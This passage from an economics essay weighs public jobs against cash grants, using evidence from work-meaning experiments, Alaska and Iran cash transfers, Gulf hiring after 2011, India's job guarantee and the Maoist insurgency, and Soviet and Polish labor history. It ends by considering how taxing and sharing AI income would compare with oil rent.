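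States must also suspend the work for up to 60 days a year during sowing and harvest. This will please farmers who need laborers, and it should reduce displacement, since outside jobs in India took workers from private employers mainly in busy months. But laborers have the most bargaining power in those months, and they will lose the option of public work, which helped push up their pay. If the gains in Andhra Pradesh came mostly from having that option, 25 extra days of work in the slack season may not make up for losing it at harvest and sowing.

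### Does the work have to be useful?

Most workers seem to want more from a job than a reason to leave the house, so it probably matters what a government hires them to do. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), students earned two dollars for their first Lego figure and 11 cents less for each further one. Those who saw their finished figures line up on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take each one apart as they built the next averaged 7.2.

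Both groups did the same work on the same pay scale. But students in the first group stopped after a figure that paid about 94 cents, and those in the second stopped after one that paid about $1.32, so making the work pointless raised the pay students wanted by about 40 percent. In the terms used for the ministry clerk, useless work produces nothing (*v* is zero) and also raises *r*.

Few people in ordinary jobs think their work is useless. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) found that 8 percent of workers in 47 countries thought their job was useless to society, and another 17 percent had doubts. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that a large share of office work is pointless and that the people who do it know this. He cited a British poll in which 37 percent of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, but surveys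 with more direct questions about usefulness get much lower figures.

Hussam and colleagues cite research by Soffia, Wood and Burchell in which 94 percent of people in supposedly useless or alienating jobs considered their work meaningful. Those who felt useless had worse mental wellbeing. Soffia and colleagues linked that feeling mainly to poor management and a lack of respect. Giving someone a more valuable task may therefore not help if their manager still treats them badly.

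In the camp, the researchers told workers that aid groups would use their data to plan services. The workers' sense of standing in the community hardly changed, which suggests that this purpose was not the main source of the benefit. But every worker heard the same explanation, so we can't tell how they would have fared if they had thought nobody would use the data. Quinz and Flecker interviewed participants in the Marienthal program for a separate evaluation and concluded that the program helped only because the work was purposeful and suited people's health and circumstances.

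An overstaffed ministry is a harder test, because its employees can see that there is too little to do. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Their better pay and conditions could explain the difference, even if the work itself doesn't improve their well-being. The comparison also doesn't show how public employees would feel if they received the same salary and stayed at home.

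### Cash from oil in Alaska and Iran

A common worry about paying cash is that people will stop working and lose the other benefits of a job. Alaska has paid almost all its residents a dividend every year since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had similar labor markets before the dividend began.

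They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less because they had more money, while others found work because their neighbors were spending more. The dividend is also too small to replace a salary. A family of four might receive $6,000 a year.

Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes. In December 2010, the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long kept low, and began paying 455,000 rials (then about $45) a month for each person. More than 70 million people received the money, and it came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. In *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that the payments made Iranians work less overall.

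Even people who become rich rarely give up work. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working, although the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million in today's money. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours instead of quitting. But most winners already had a job, so the studies are weak evidence of whether a young person with a guaranteed income would ever start one.

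People who receive cash can still get the other benefits of work if private jobs are available. The refugees in Bangladesh could not, because there were almost no jobs for them. The case for public jobs over cash is therefore strongest where people have no other way to find work, which is also where public hiring displaces the least private employment.

Cash payments also have to keep up with inflation. The Iranian government never adjusted its payment of 455,000 rials, though inflation passed 30 percent in some years. The payment lost more than half its purchasing power within about four years and roughly seven-eighths within ten. Inflation also reduced the real value of the new fuel prices, so the subsidies the cash was supposed to replace gradually came back. The payments had also cost more than the government gained from the higher fuel prices, and covering the gap probably added to inflation.

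Alaska's dividend comes from the returns on its oil fund, but politicians still decide how much to pay. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state budget in deficit, the governor vetoed half of the money for the dividend, which reduced it to $1,022 per resident. Governments can also cut the real value of public salaries, as Egypt did for years by letting inflation outpace its civil servants' pay.

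### Replacing Gulf posts with a cash grant

One proposal for the Gulf monarchies, and for other countries with very large oil incomes per person, is to share the money through an equal, unconditional grant to every adult citizen instead of through surplus public jobs and cheap energy. The government would fund the grant at first by raising energy prices, and later also with the savings from hiring fewer people.

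Existing civil servants would keep their jobs under the proposal. Their grant would count as part of their present salary, so their take-home pay would not change. In early 2017, Saudi citizens earned an average of about 2,800 dollars a month in government and 2,000 in private firms. Ending energy subsidies at their 2011 level could have paid for a grant of about 900 dollars a month. The grant would change a Saudi's choice as follows.

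| Monthly income in dollars | Government post | Private job | No job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the grant | 2,800 | 2,000 | 0 |
| With a grant of 900 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 900 |

The private job now pays slightly more than the government post, so young people have less reason to wait for a ministry to hire them. Those who would never have got a post gain the most. For many of Kuwait's unemployed young women, a grant would be the first income they have had of their own.

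The argument for the grant is that it would work like a wage subsidy. A Saudi who needs 2,000 dollars a month could accept 1,100 from a firm and compete with migrants, who earned about 1,000. But in the table, taking a private job adds 2,000 dollars to a citizen's income with or without the grant, and people who already receive 900 dollars from the grant may be less eager to earn more. The grant makes private work more attractive compared with a government post, but not compared with staying at home. The United Arab Emirates' top-ups make private work more attractive compared with staying at home, because citizens receive them only if they take a private job.

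One objection to a cash grant is that citizens would become idle. Supporters can reply that many already are, either in overstaffed offices or outside the labor force. In the four richest Gulf monarchies, only 36 to 51 percent of working-age citizens had or wanted a job, compared with a world average of 69 percent. Unlike a benefit for the poor, the grant would also not shrink when someone found work. These replies are most convincing in Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the grant would be modest, and less so in Qatar or Kuwait, where it could be large enough that many people would never need a job.

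Another risk is that the government would pay the grant and then start hiring again. Under the proposal, it would start the grant and stop the hiring at the same time, and explain the bargain publicly, so that officials could point to the grant when people demand jobs. But no court could make a ruler keep this bargain, and Iran's experience shows how easily old subsidies return. A government that uses jobs to control people would also lose some of its power, because everyone would receive the grant.

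A basic income would face less opposition over taxes in the Gulf than in Europe or America, because the money comes from oil. Oil income varies, so the proposal would tie the grant to average oil income over many years, or eventually to the returns on the state's investments. A grant based on each month's sales would have been very hard to maintain when Kuwait's exports stopped in 2026. Higher energy prices would hurt migrants, who would not receive the grant, so the government would have to raise them gradually and let migrants move to better-paying employers.

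The grant would not replace the other things that some citizens get from a government job, such as a reason to leave the house or a respectable position outside the family. But a little work may be enough to provide them. The refugees benefited from less than eight hours a week, and Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people benefited from volunteering for only an hour or two. A Gulf government could therefore pay everyone the grant and offer a few hours of useful public work to those who wanted it. Since nobody would depend on these jobs for an income, the government could learn how much people valued the work itself by seeing how little it had to pay to fill them.

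## Do public jobs win loyalty and prevent unrest?

Public jobs may lead people to approve of their rulers, to accept the political system as rightful, or merely not to protest. Each of these can occur without the others, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. An American voter may detest the president and still think the election was fair. A clerk in a dictatorship may think the whole system is a fraud and stay quiet to keep a salary. The citizens of a calm country with a large public payroll may therefore be loyal, or they may be waiting until it is safe to say what they think.

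### State employees in autocracies

Using survey data on people's work histories in 27 post-communist countries, Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, found that under autocracy, people who had made their careers in the state sector supported democracy less than others did. The effect was strongest among middle-class professionals. Political scientists had long expected a growing middle class to demand democracy, but autocratic states often employ much of the middle class themselves, in administration, public services and state enterprises. Rosenfeld's book *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2021) uses this finding to explain why Russia became more authoritarian while its middle class grew rapidly.

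A state engineer may be wary of free elections because a new government could take away her post. People who already trust the state may also be more likely to choose a state career, and work histories can't fully rule that out. In either case, less support for democracy doesn't imply approval of the ruler, since the engineer may think the president is corrupt and still prefer him to the risk of losing her job.

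Approval of the government seems to depend on the kind of public job. In April and May 2018, the political scientist Nimah Mazaheri and colleagues asked about 600 Saudis and 560 Emiratis to rate their government on matters such as creating jobs, helping the poor and improving health services. Khan reports in *Seminar Summary — Not All Jobs Are Created Equal* that citizens who worked in ministries gave higher ratings than those who did not work for the government. Public employees outside the ministries were more negative.

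Ministry jobs carry more prestige and better chances of promotion, and the people in them tend to be older, richer, better educated and male. Their ratings of the government may reflect a comfortable life more than gratitude for a job. They also have the most to lose if they criticize a monarchy to a survey interviewer. Mazaheri suggested that public employees outside the ministries, such as those in the courts, see more waste and corruption. If so, a government that expands its payroll with less prestigious jobs may make more of its employees critical of it.

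### New Deal aid, patriotism and votes

Loyalty to the country is easier to distinguish from support for its leaders in a democracy. Caprettini and Voth (2023), in *New Deal, New Patriots*, measured Americans' loyalty to their country during the Second World War by counting Army volunteers, medals for bravery and purchases of war bonds, which tied up people's money for ten years without paying extra interest in return. Counties that had received more New Deal money had more of all three. A doubling of spending was associated with about 8 percent more volunteers and 19 percent more bond purchases.

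To test whether these counties had always been more patriotic, Caprettini and Voth compared counties within the same state and adjusted for volunteering and medals in the First World War. They also looked for differences in aid unrelated to patriotism. Farmers got more federal help in counties that had droughts between 1933 and 1939, and in districts whose congressman had long served on the House Agriculture Committee. Counties that received more farm aid for these reasons also made greater sacrifices in the Second World War. By this estimate, doubling the aid added 0.19 volunteers per 100 residents, compared with an average of 0.6.

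Droughts before 1933, when Washington gave farmers little help, did not predict patriotism in the Second World War. That makes it more likely that the aid, rather than the hardship, influenced patriotism.

This evidence is about farm payments. To study jobs, Caprettini and Voth linked Army records to the 1940 census and found that men who worked for the WPA were about a third more likely to volunteer than other men with little schooling. The result held when they compared men of the same age, income, education and race. WPA workers may have volunteered more because they gave up very little, since the average WPA wage was $54 a month and a private earned $50 from 1942, plus food and housing. Caprettini and Voth argue against this explanation because unemployed men, who had even less to give up, were no more likely than others to volunteer.

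Across counties, relief jobs predicted patriotism less consistently than farm aid, mortgage relief or payments to the elderly and single mothers. Americans seem to have responded to help in hard times whatever form it took, and nothing in the study suggests that jobs won more loyalty than cash payments.

The aid also created resentment. The government paid farmers to leave land idle, which put many farmhands out of work. Farmhands volunteered less where these payments were larger.

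The effect on patriotism was about as large in counties that had hardly voted for Roosevelt as in his strongholds, so people were not simply repaying the president. New Deal money also won some votes. Shawn Kantor, Price Fishback and John Wallis estimated in 2013 that raising a county's relief and public works spending from nothing to the average added 2 to 2.5 percentage points to the Democrats' long-run share of the vote. That could decide a close election, but it was small compared with Roosevelt's 24-point margin in 1936.

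### The Gulf's hiring packages of 2011

When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Gulf monarchies offered their citizens money and government jobs.

Bahrain's king promised 1,000 dinars (about 2,650 dollars) to every family on February 11, three days before a planned protest. The protest still grew into a mass movement for an elected government. Crowds may have exceeded 100,000, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. In early March the government offered 20,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, but the protests continued. The monarchy then called in Saudi troops and crushed the movement (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). In the following months, public and private employers dismissed more than 4,000 people, many of them for joining protests or strikes, though most later got their jobs back.

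In the model where a ruler hires just enough citizens to prevent a revolt, the jobs go to people at random. But in Bahrain, where the ruling family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, the state had largely kept Shia out of police and army jobs. Adding more of these jobs did little for Shia who complained that the state treated them as a threat.

In 2011, protesters in the Omani port city of Sohar demanded jobs, higher pay and the removal of corrupt ministers. After police killed a protester, Sultan Qaboos ordered 50,000 new jobs and a monthly benefit for job seekers. He also replaced much of the cabinet, and the army cleared the remaining protesters from Sohar that spring. The government survived, but unemployed graduates protested again in 2018 and 2019. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Oman, Ten Years After the Arab Spring*, they wanted economic reform and more public jobs, and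 neither they nor the 2011 protesters were trying to destabilize the regime. In May 2021, hundreds of job seekers protested again. Al-Monitor (2021) reports that the new sultan sent in security forces and announced 32,000 full- and part-time government jobs. Young Omanis now had good reason to think that protesting was a way to get hired, since job announcements had followed the protests of both 2011 and 2021.

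Saudi Arabia spent the most, about $130 billion over several years. It announced a first package in February 2011 and a much larger one on March 18. The second included 60,000 security jobs, a higher minimum wage for public employees and a new unemployment benefit. But the "day of rage" that activists had called for March 11 had already failed, so the larger package can't have caused it to fail. The government had banned demonstrations, filled Riyadh with police and persuaded senior clerics to condemn protest. In the Eastern Province, where many of the country's Shia live, protests continued for about two years despite the spending.

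Kuwait is the strongest counterexample to the idea that public jobs prevent protest, because most of its working citizens already had one. The emir also gave every citizen 1,000 dinars in early 2011. That autumn, public employees went on strike for higher pay. In November, protesters angry about corruption stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned. A year later, a change to the voting rules set off some of the largest demonstrations in Kuwait's history. But few protesters wanted to remove the monarchy.

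Since every government used police as well as money, these cases cannot show what the jobs achieved alone. They are consistent with the view that public jobs make citizens less likely to try to overthrow a ruler but do not stop them from demanding more. Jobs are also an expensive way to end a protest. Bahrain's one-time gift cost 1,000 dinars per family, while a post that pays 700 dinars a month costs 252,000 dinars over a thirty-year career, and the next generation will want posts too.

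### India's job guarantee and the Maoist insurgency

Governments also hope that jobs will weaken armed rebellions, which often recruit among the poor. When India introduced its rural job guarantee in February 2006, it began with 200 of the poorest districts, including many where Maoist rebels, also called Naxalites, were active. Some researchers have since found that the guarantee increased the violence, while others have found that it reduced it.

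The government had chosen those districts by ranking each state's districts by poverty and taking the poorest first, up to a quota for the state. In *Guns and butter?* (2017), Khanna and Zimmermann compared districts just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups were about equally poor and had been about equally violent before the program, so the program is the most likely reason for any difference that appeared afterward.

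Over the next 14 months, the program added roughly 0.55 to 0.75 deaths per district each month, more than doubling the usual rate in the affected areas. Most of the additional dead were Maoists, and the police started many of the fights. The rebels also attacked more civilians. They had sometimes left leaflets beside the bodies of people they killed, accusing the dead of informing. Khanna and Zimmermann think villagers who expected to benefit from the program began telling the police where the rebels were. They cannot rule out that both sides were fighting over the money the program would bring.

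Their calculation that the program led to about 914 more deaths in a year is hard to believe, because their data contain only 2,030 deaths over 39 months, or about 625 a year. The estimate is for districts near the cutoff and may not apply to the rest. It also leaves out 32 districts with heavy Maoist violence, which got the program early regardless of how poor they were.

Thiemo Fetzer's 2020 study covered a longer period and a different outcome. Farm incomes in India depend on the monsoon, and before the guarantee, poor rains led to more violence. According to Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* of the study, this link disappeared once the guarantee began. When rainfall was 1 percent lower, participation rose by about 0.46 percent, and farm wages no longer fell in dry years. People who could earn a wage on public works had less reason to support the rebels when the harvest failed.

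Both results can be right. Imagine a district where 10 people die in a year of good rains and 20 in a year of poor rains. In the program's first year, police act on tips from villagers and 25 people die. After that, the rebels are weaker and public work replaces lost farm income, so 10 people die each year whatever the weather. Someone studying the first year will conclude that the program increased violence, while someone studying rainfall over a decade will conclude that it reduced it. Khanna and Zimmermann reconcile the findings similarly.

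Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2017), in *(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, also found a large long-run fall in violence, concentrated in Andhra Pradesh, which ran the program unusually well. But the state also had an elite police force that specialized in fighting Maoists, so the jobs may explain only part of the fall. Nationally, Sustainable Security's *Development for Peace* (2017) reports that the number of severely affected districts fell from 51 in 2007 to 12 in 2013, but India also greatly increased its security forces in those years.

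The explanations imply different things about loyalty. Villagers who risk their lives to inform on rebels must expect the government to keep its promises. Under Fetzer's explanation, they need not trust or even like the government, as long as it pays them when the rains fail.

### Citizens shut out of government jobs

When governments cannot hire every citizen who expects a government job, the people left out may become a political force. Hertog (2025) argues in *When rentier patronage breaks down* that this has happened in the Gulf, where population growth and tighter budgets have put these jobs out of reach for many young citizens. Hertog considers these outsiders a new social class and sees their exclusion as one key to the region's unrest since the late 2000s.

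This challenges rentier state theory, which held that such countries would not develop classes with opposing interests because all citizens lived off the state. Insiders benefit from cheap migrant labor as employers of household staff and as customers, while outsiders have to compete with it. Hertog reports that labor organizations representing outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, which few would have expected of Gulf citizens a generation ago.

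The sense of exclusion goes beyond pay. Crystal Ennis, who studies Omani labor markets, found that many young Omanis feel they do not belong in their own country's private sector. In the United Arab Emirates, according to *Reforms or deforms* (2025), citizens worry about being pushed from secure public jobs into precarious private ones, and some fear that foreigners will end up with higher standing than citizens.

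Still, people with a shared grievance do not always act together. Many outsiders hope to become insiders, and a young man who thinks he may get a ministry post next year has little reason to campaign against the privileges of ministry staff. Oman's protesters, for example, asked for more public jobs rather than an end to the system that made those jobs desirable.

In a column for the Economic Research Forum, Hertog argues that Arab rulers protect public employees from reform because they are desperate for middle-class support. This hurts people without public jobs, because money spent on existing staff cannot fund new posts or benefits for the unemployed. Few existing posts open up either, because public employees almost never leave their jobs.

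A government can also spread its money over fewer people by reducing the number of citizens. Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* interprets Kuwait's recent campaign to revoke citizenship this way. A December 2024 decree made the citizenship that foreign-born women had gained by marriage subject to review, and about 2,500 women lost theirs in January 2025 alone. The government gives legal reasons for the campaign, so the financial motive is an interpretation, but everyone who loses citizenship also loses the claim to a citizen's job and benefits. Noria Research thinks the growing number of outsiders could cause popular discontent.

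### The Soviet social contract

Some Western scholars argued that Soviet workers stayed quiet after Stalin because of an unwritten bargain, in which the state provided secure jobs, stable prices and fairly equal pay, and workers stayed out of politics. In *The Soviet Social Contract and Why It Failed* (1993), the political scientist Linda Cook asked whether Soviet leaders behaved as if such a bargain bound them. The workers' quiet alone would be weak evidence of a bargain, since people also stay quiet out of fear.

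Cook found that Leonid Brezhnev's government, in power from 1964 to 1982, usually kept its side of the bargain, even when this was expensive. It went on subsidizing food as the cost rose, and it avoided reforms that would have put many people out of work.

In June 1962, the Soviet government raised the price of meat by about 30 percent just as a locomotive factory in the southern city of Novocherkassk was cutting its workers' pay. The workers went on strike over prices and pay, not unemployment. They marched on the local party headquarters, and troops killed 26 people. Wary of more unrest, Soviet leaders avoided another general increase in basic food prices for almost three decades.

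Repression could also explain much of the quiet. When a former miner, Vladimir Klebanov, founded an independent trade union in the late 1970s, the authorities sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Workers never agreed to the supposed contract and could enforce it only by causing trouble. The idea of a contract describes what the leaders thought they had to provide better than it describes what workers believed.

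Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the state allowed more open protest while it was failing to keep its side of the bargain. In July 1989 several hundred thousand coal miners went on strike. They still had their jobs, but the shops had run out of soap and many foods. In April 1991 the government raised food prices sharply, and tens of thousands of workers in Minsk, until then a quiet city, walked out and soon demanded that the government resign. Because both changes happened together, nobody can say whether the broken bargain would have caused such strikes if protest had remained as dangerous as before.

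### Poland in 1980

Polish workers had jobs as secure as those of Soviet workers, and they rebelled repeatedly. In December 1970 they protested against higher food prices, and troops killed more than 40 people. The party replaced its leader and soon canceled the increases. It tried to raise prices again in June 1976 and gave up within a day. When it raised meat prices in July 1980, strikes spread across the country.

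In August 1980, managers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk fired Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and labor activist who was five months from retirement. Her coworkers went on strike to get her reinstated. Within days, they and other strikers had issued 21 demands. The first was for trade unions free of party control, and others included higher pay and more meat. The government accepted the demands on August 31. The new union, Solidarity, grew to about 10 million members in a country of 36 million, including about a million of the Communist Party's 3 million members.

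Full employment may have made the revolt easier. In a 1943 essay, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki predicted that employers in a capitalist country would dislike lasting full employment because workers would no longer fear dismissal. Workers in a socialist state can lose that fear too. If a shipyard is short of welders, it can't easily replace those who strike, and a welder who loses one job can find another.

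Public ownership also gave workers all over Poland the same opponent. The state set the price of meat, paid the wages, ran the shops and commanded the police, so people with complaints about food blamed the government rather than a private shopkeeper.

In December 1981 Poland's army imposed martial law, banned strikes and interned thousands of activists. The country was fairly quiet for most of the next seven years. But in June 1989, when unemployment was still close to zero, the government allowed a partly free election, and Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The government had stopped the revolt by force, which won it no support, and four decades of guaranteed jobs had not won it enough to avoid this defeat.

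### Gratitude and entitlement

Public jobs might win loyalty because people are grateful for them, or people might come to feel entitled to them, so that providing the jobs earns little thanks and withdrawing them causes anger. If gratitude is stronger, a job program should keep earning support for as long as it runs, whereas if entitlement is stronger, support should fade as people get used to the program and fall further if it disappoints them.

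India introduced its job guarantee in some districts earlier than others, which lets researchers test whether it won votes. *May There Be Victory* (Zimmermann 2015) compared how these districts voted in the 2009 general election. Where officials ran the program badly, the government had less support in the early districts. This pattern was weaker where the program ran well, and incumbents of any party benefited there. Voters in the newest districts were responding mainly to the promise of 100 days of work. Those in the early districts knew that the program provided closer to 30 in practice, as the University of Georgia's *India Fights Rebels with Jobs Program* reports.

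That looks more like disappointment than a sense of entitlement, since many households never received what the law had promised. But disappointment also depends on the promise, because a village without a promise of 100 days of work might have been glad of 30.

Gratitude can also turn into entitlement from one generation to the next. A Polish peasant who left a poor village for a steelworks in 1950 could compare the new life with the old one. The peasant's children, in their twenties by 1980, had never known unemployment and compared their lives with what the government had promised or what they heard about the West. Likewise, a Kuwaiti whose father was a pearl diver may see a ministry post differently from one whose father also worked at the ministry.

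Once people feel entitled to public jobs, a last-minute offer may do little to calm unrest. On February 7, 2011, with crowds filling central Cairo, Egypt's government announced a 15 percent raise for public employees, but President Hosni Mubarak resigned four days later.

Historians write more about strikes than about quiet years, so the history of revolts may overstate how strongly people react to losing what they expect. Some losses also produce only scattered protests, as late pay did in Russia and layoffs did in China. Still, a government that hands out jobs to win support should expect to gain less from them over time, even though taking them away remains just as politically risky.

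### Stability in autocracies and legitimacy in democracies

An autocrat can stay in power even if people don't believe in the system. It may be enough that state employees fear change, as in the countries Rosenfeld studied, and that the police are loyal. Public jobs can help with both. But people who depend on the state for a living hide their opinions, so a ruler who relies on public jobs learns little about what people really think. The regime can look secure until protest becomes safer, as it did in Poland in 1989.

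In a democracy, the aim is for people to accept the system even when they dislike the government. Roosevelt thought economic security was necessary for this, and told Congress in 1944 that hungry and jobless people were "the stuff of which dictatorships are made". The wartime record is some evidence for that view, since aid strengthened people's commitment to the country even where few supported the president. The record doesn't show that the aid had to take the form of work.

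Elections also give people who are angry about jobs an alternative to rebellion. The coalition that created India's job guarantee won the 2009 election and lost the 2014 one. Its opponents took office peacefully and kept the guarantee for more than a decade before replacing it. Polish workers angry about meat prices in 1980 could not vote the government out, so they had to challenge the party's hold on power.

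Elections can do this only if public employees are free to vote against the people who pay them. Even the United States, with a secret ballot and many private employers, needed the Hatch Act to protect WPA workers from political pressure. In a country where most voters depended on a public job, such rules would matter more, and the politicians who enforced them would have more to gain from breaking them.

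## Does the comparison hold when the income comes from AI?

Gulf governments could pay their citizens salaries because they owned the oil. But private companies own the leading AI systems, and most countries are home to none of these companies. A government that wants to share AI income, through public jobs or otherwise, first has to collect it.

### Who receives the income

An oil field cannot move to a country with lower taxes, and in the Gulf its rent goes from a state company to the treasury. But a blockade can cut off that income, as happened to Kuwait in 2026. AI companies sell their services over the internet, which is harder to blockade, but they can book much of their profit in a country with low taxes.

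Some of what AI needs, such as data centers and power plants, stays in place. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to become the main limit on growth, so that their owners eventually receive almost all income. A government could tax these machines where they stand, though a heavy tax would discourage companies from building more. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) instead assumes that competition drives down the return on machines, while the company that owns the AI model keeps charging far more than the model costs to run.

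Wossnig simulates a country like Britain whose firms license AI from a foreign owner. The owner's markup is about 13 percent of national output every year. Firms pay it as part of a license fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits, so corporate tax misses nearly all of it, though other taxes capture more.

| Policy in the simulation | Revenue, percent of output | Share of the country's capital owned abroad |
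|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Full set of domestic measures | 5.2 | 48% |

The foreign owner ends up with so much of the country's capital because the simulation includes no trade in goods, so the owner can buy little except British assets. The 13 percent figure also comes from an assumed markup. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable because it stays the same when Wossnig changes the markup. A real government would have less freedom to set these taxes, because tax treaties cap taxes on license fees and the United States has fought digital levies.

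On this account, most countries would be more like an oil importer than like Kuwait. The United States would be closer to Kuwait, because several of the leading AI companies are American. When Wossnig assumes that the AI owners live in the country, the money stays there and the government can collect some of it through a wealth tax, but inequality rises. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one household owns everything), is 0.60 with domestic owners and 0.54 with foreign ones.

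Gulf rulers can share oil rent without first taking it from private shareholders, but an American government that wanted to share AI income would have to take it from shareholders, who are a small group. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock, and they expect AI to have even fewer owners.

AI rent may also be less durable than oil rent. Oil exporters agree to limit production to keep prices up. By contrast, if several companies offer equally good AI and compete on price, most of the gain will go to customers, and the government will have less rent to hand out as salaries. But if a few companies dominate, they can charge more. In Wossnig's more extreme cases, the rent grows to a quarter of output or close to half.

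### Taxing an economy with few wages

Rich countries now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that such a tax could raise as the labor share falls. Let *s* be the labor share, and let *ε* measure how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. The maximum revenue, as a share of output, is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}$$

Suppose *ε* is 0.5. With a labor share of 60 percent, a wage tax could raise at most 46 percent of output, at a tax rate of 77 percent. With a labor share of 20 percent, it could raise at most 18 percent, at a rate of 91 percent. American governments collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes, and wage taxes alone could not raise that much if the labor share fell below 29 percent. Voters would probably reject tax rates well below these.

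Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing consumption as long as people still do most of the consuming. This tax applies to whatever people spend, whether they earned it, inherited it or received it as dividends, and a constant rate gives them no reason to save less. Raising all of America's current tax revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5 percent. But a British consumption tax would not apply to what a foreign AI owner spends in California.

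They also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the income, so the government would have to tax the capital itself. A high tax would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future. They put that discount rate at around 4 percent. Norway's guideline of spending 3 percent of its oil fund each year follows similar reasoning.

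A government that relied on income from AI would be spending money that hardly any of its citizens had produced. This is close to Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, except that AI income need not come from abroad.

### The intelligence curse

Even a government that can collect AI income might not share it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments build schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that companies offer good pay and benefits to keep their staff. A government that lives on oil has less need for productive citizens, which Drago and Laine see as a core cause of the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. They expect AI that can replace most workers to create the same incentives everywhere, because governments would then live on taxes from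 AI companies and the firms that use AI.

They think these incentives would be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil companies still need some workers, and rulers who expect the oil to run out have a reason to develop other industries. AI keeps improving, does not run out, and could replace soldiers and officials as well as private employees.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking the sources of government revenue to see whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. But this test has a weakness, because a government can depend heavily on one source of rent and still spend it on its people, as Norway does.

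Drago and Laine dispute the common assumption that jobs such as teaching are safe because the public will always want humans to do them. They grant that parents may well want human teachers, but argue that nobody in power will have a reason to pay for schools. This is a serious objection to relying on public jobs, because useful work provides an income only if someone funds it.

Some oil states do share their revenue with the population. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which they argue leads rulers to build schools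 and clinics instead of keeping the money.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would make a ruler with advanced AI share income. The ruler could stop sharing once the danger had passed, and could use surveillance to find opponents and drones to defeat them. In Ali and Elbadawi's hiring model, if AI cut a revolt's chance of success from 30 percent to 3, the ruler could keep the peace with a tenth as many jobs.

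The argument is weaker for democracies. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that every rich country already supports many people whose labor employers value little, such as retirees and disabled people. They see no reason in principle why that could not continue. Pensions are an imperfect precedent, though, because today's workers expect to grow old and so have a stake in keeping pensions generous. Someone who owns a large share of an AI company has no reason to expect to need a public job.

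Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil harms democracy generally, only in certain periods and places, or not at all. If existing institutions matter most, rich democracies start from a better position than most oil states did.

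But democracy may have depended partly on the need for workers. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that industrial employers and governments needed an educated workforce concentrated in cities, and that these workers could strike if they had no vote. A public job would not restore that power if AI could do the work, because a strike would do the government almost no harm. Trammell and Ho compare ways to give citizens some control over capital instead. These range from shares in companies to an extreme version in which people could switch off machines they owned, much as workers withdraw their labor.

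### Migrants in the place of machines

Migrants already do most private-sector work in the Gulf, and they affect Kuwaiti graduates much as AI might affect workers elsewhere. Migrants work for less than these graduates would accept, so citizens look to the government for an income instead.

But replacing migrants with machines could free some of the money now spent on their wages. Suppose a shop in Kuwait pays a migrant 150 dinars a month, and software could do the same work for 20. The other 130 would go to the shop as profit or to its customers as lower prices, and the government could tax some of it. Kuwait would then have more to share among its citizens. If the software's foreign owner charged 140 dinars instead, nearly all the gain would leave the country. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to inequality among citizens whether foreigners or self-directed AI systems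 receive the money.

Migrant labor also benefits a wider group of citizens than AI might. Many Gulf families own a business that employs migrants or have migrants working in their homes, but few own shares in a leading AI company.

The most important difference is that AI can do office work in government, whereas migrants in the Gulf do not compete for most government jobs because those are reserved for citizens. Growiec and colleagues think that manual workers may keep their jobs longer than office workers, because robots may be scarcer than software. In Kuwait, migrants do most of the building and cleaning, while many citizens work at desks. AI could therefore replace citizens in ministries before it replaces migrants on building sites. The Gulf states have never had to find work for citizens when something cheaper could also do the government's work.

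### How automation changes r and v

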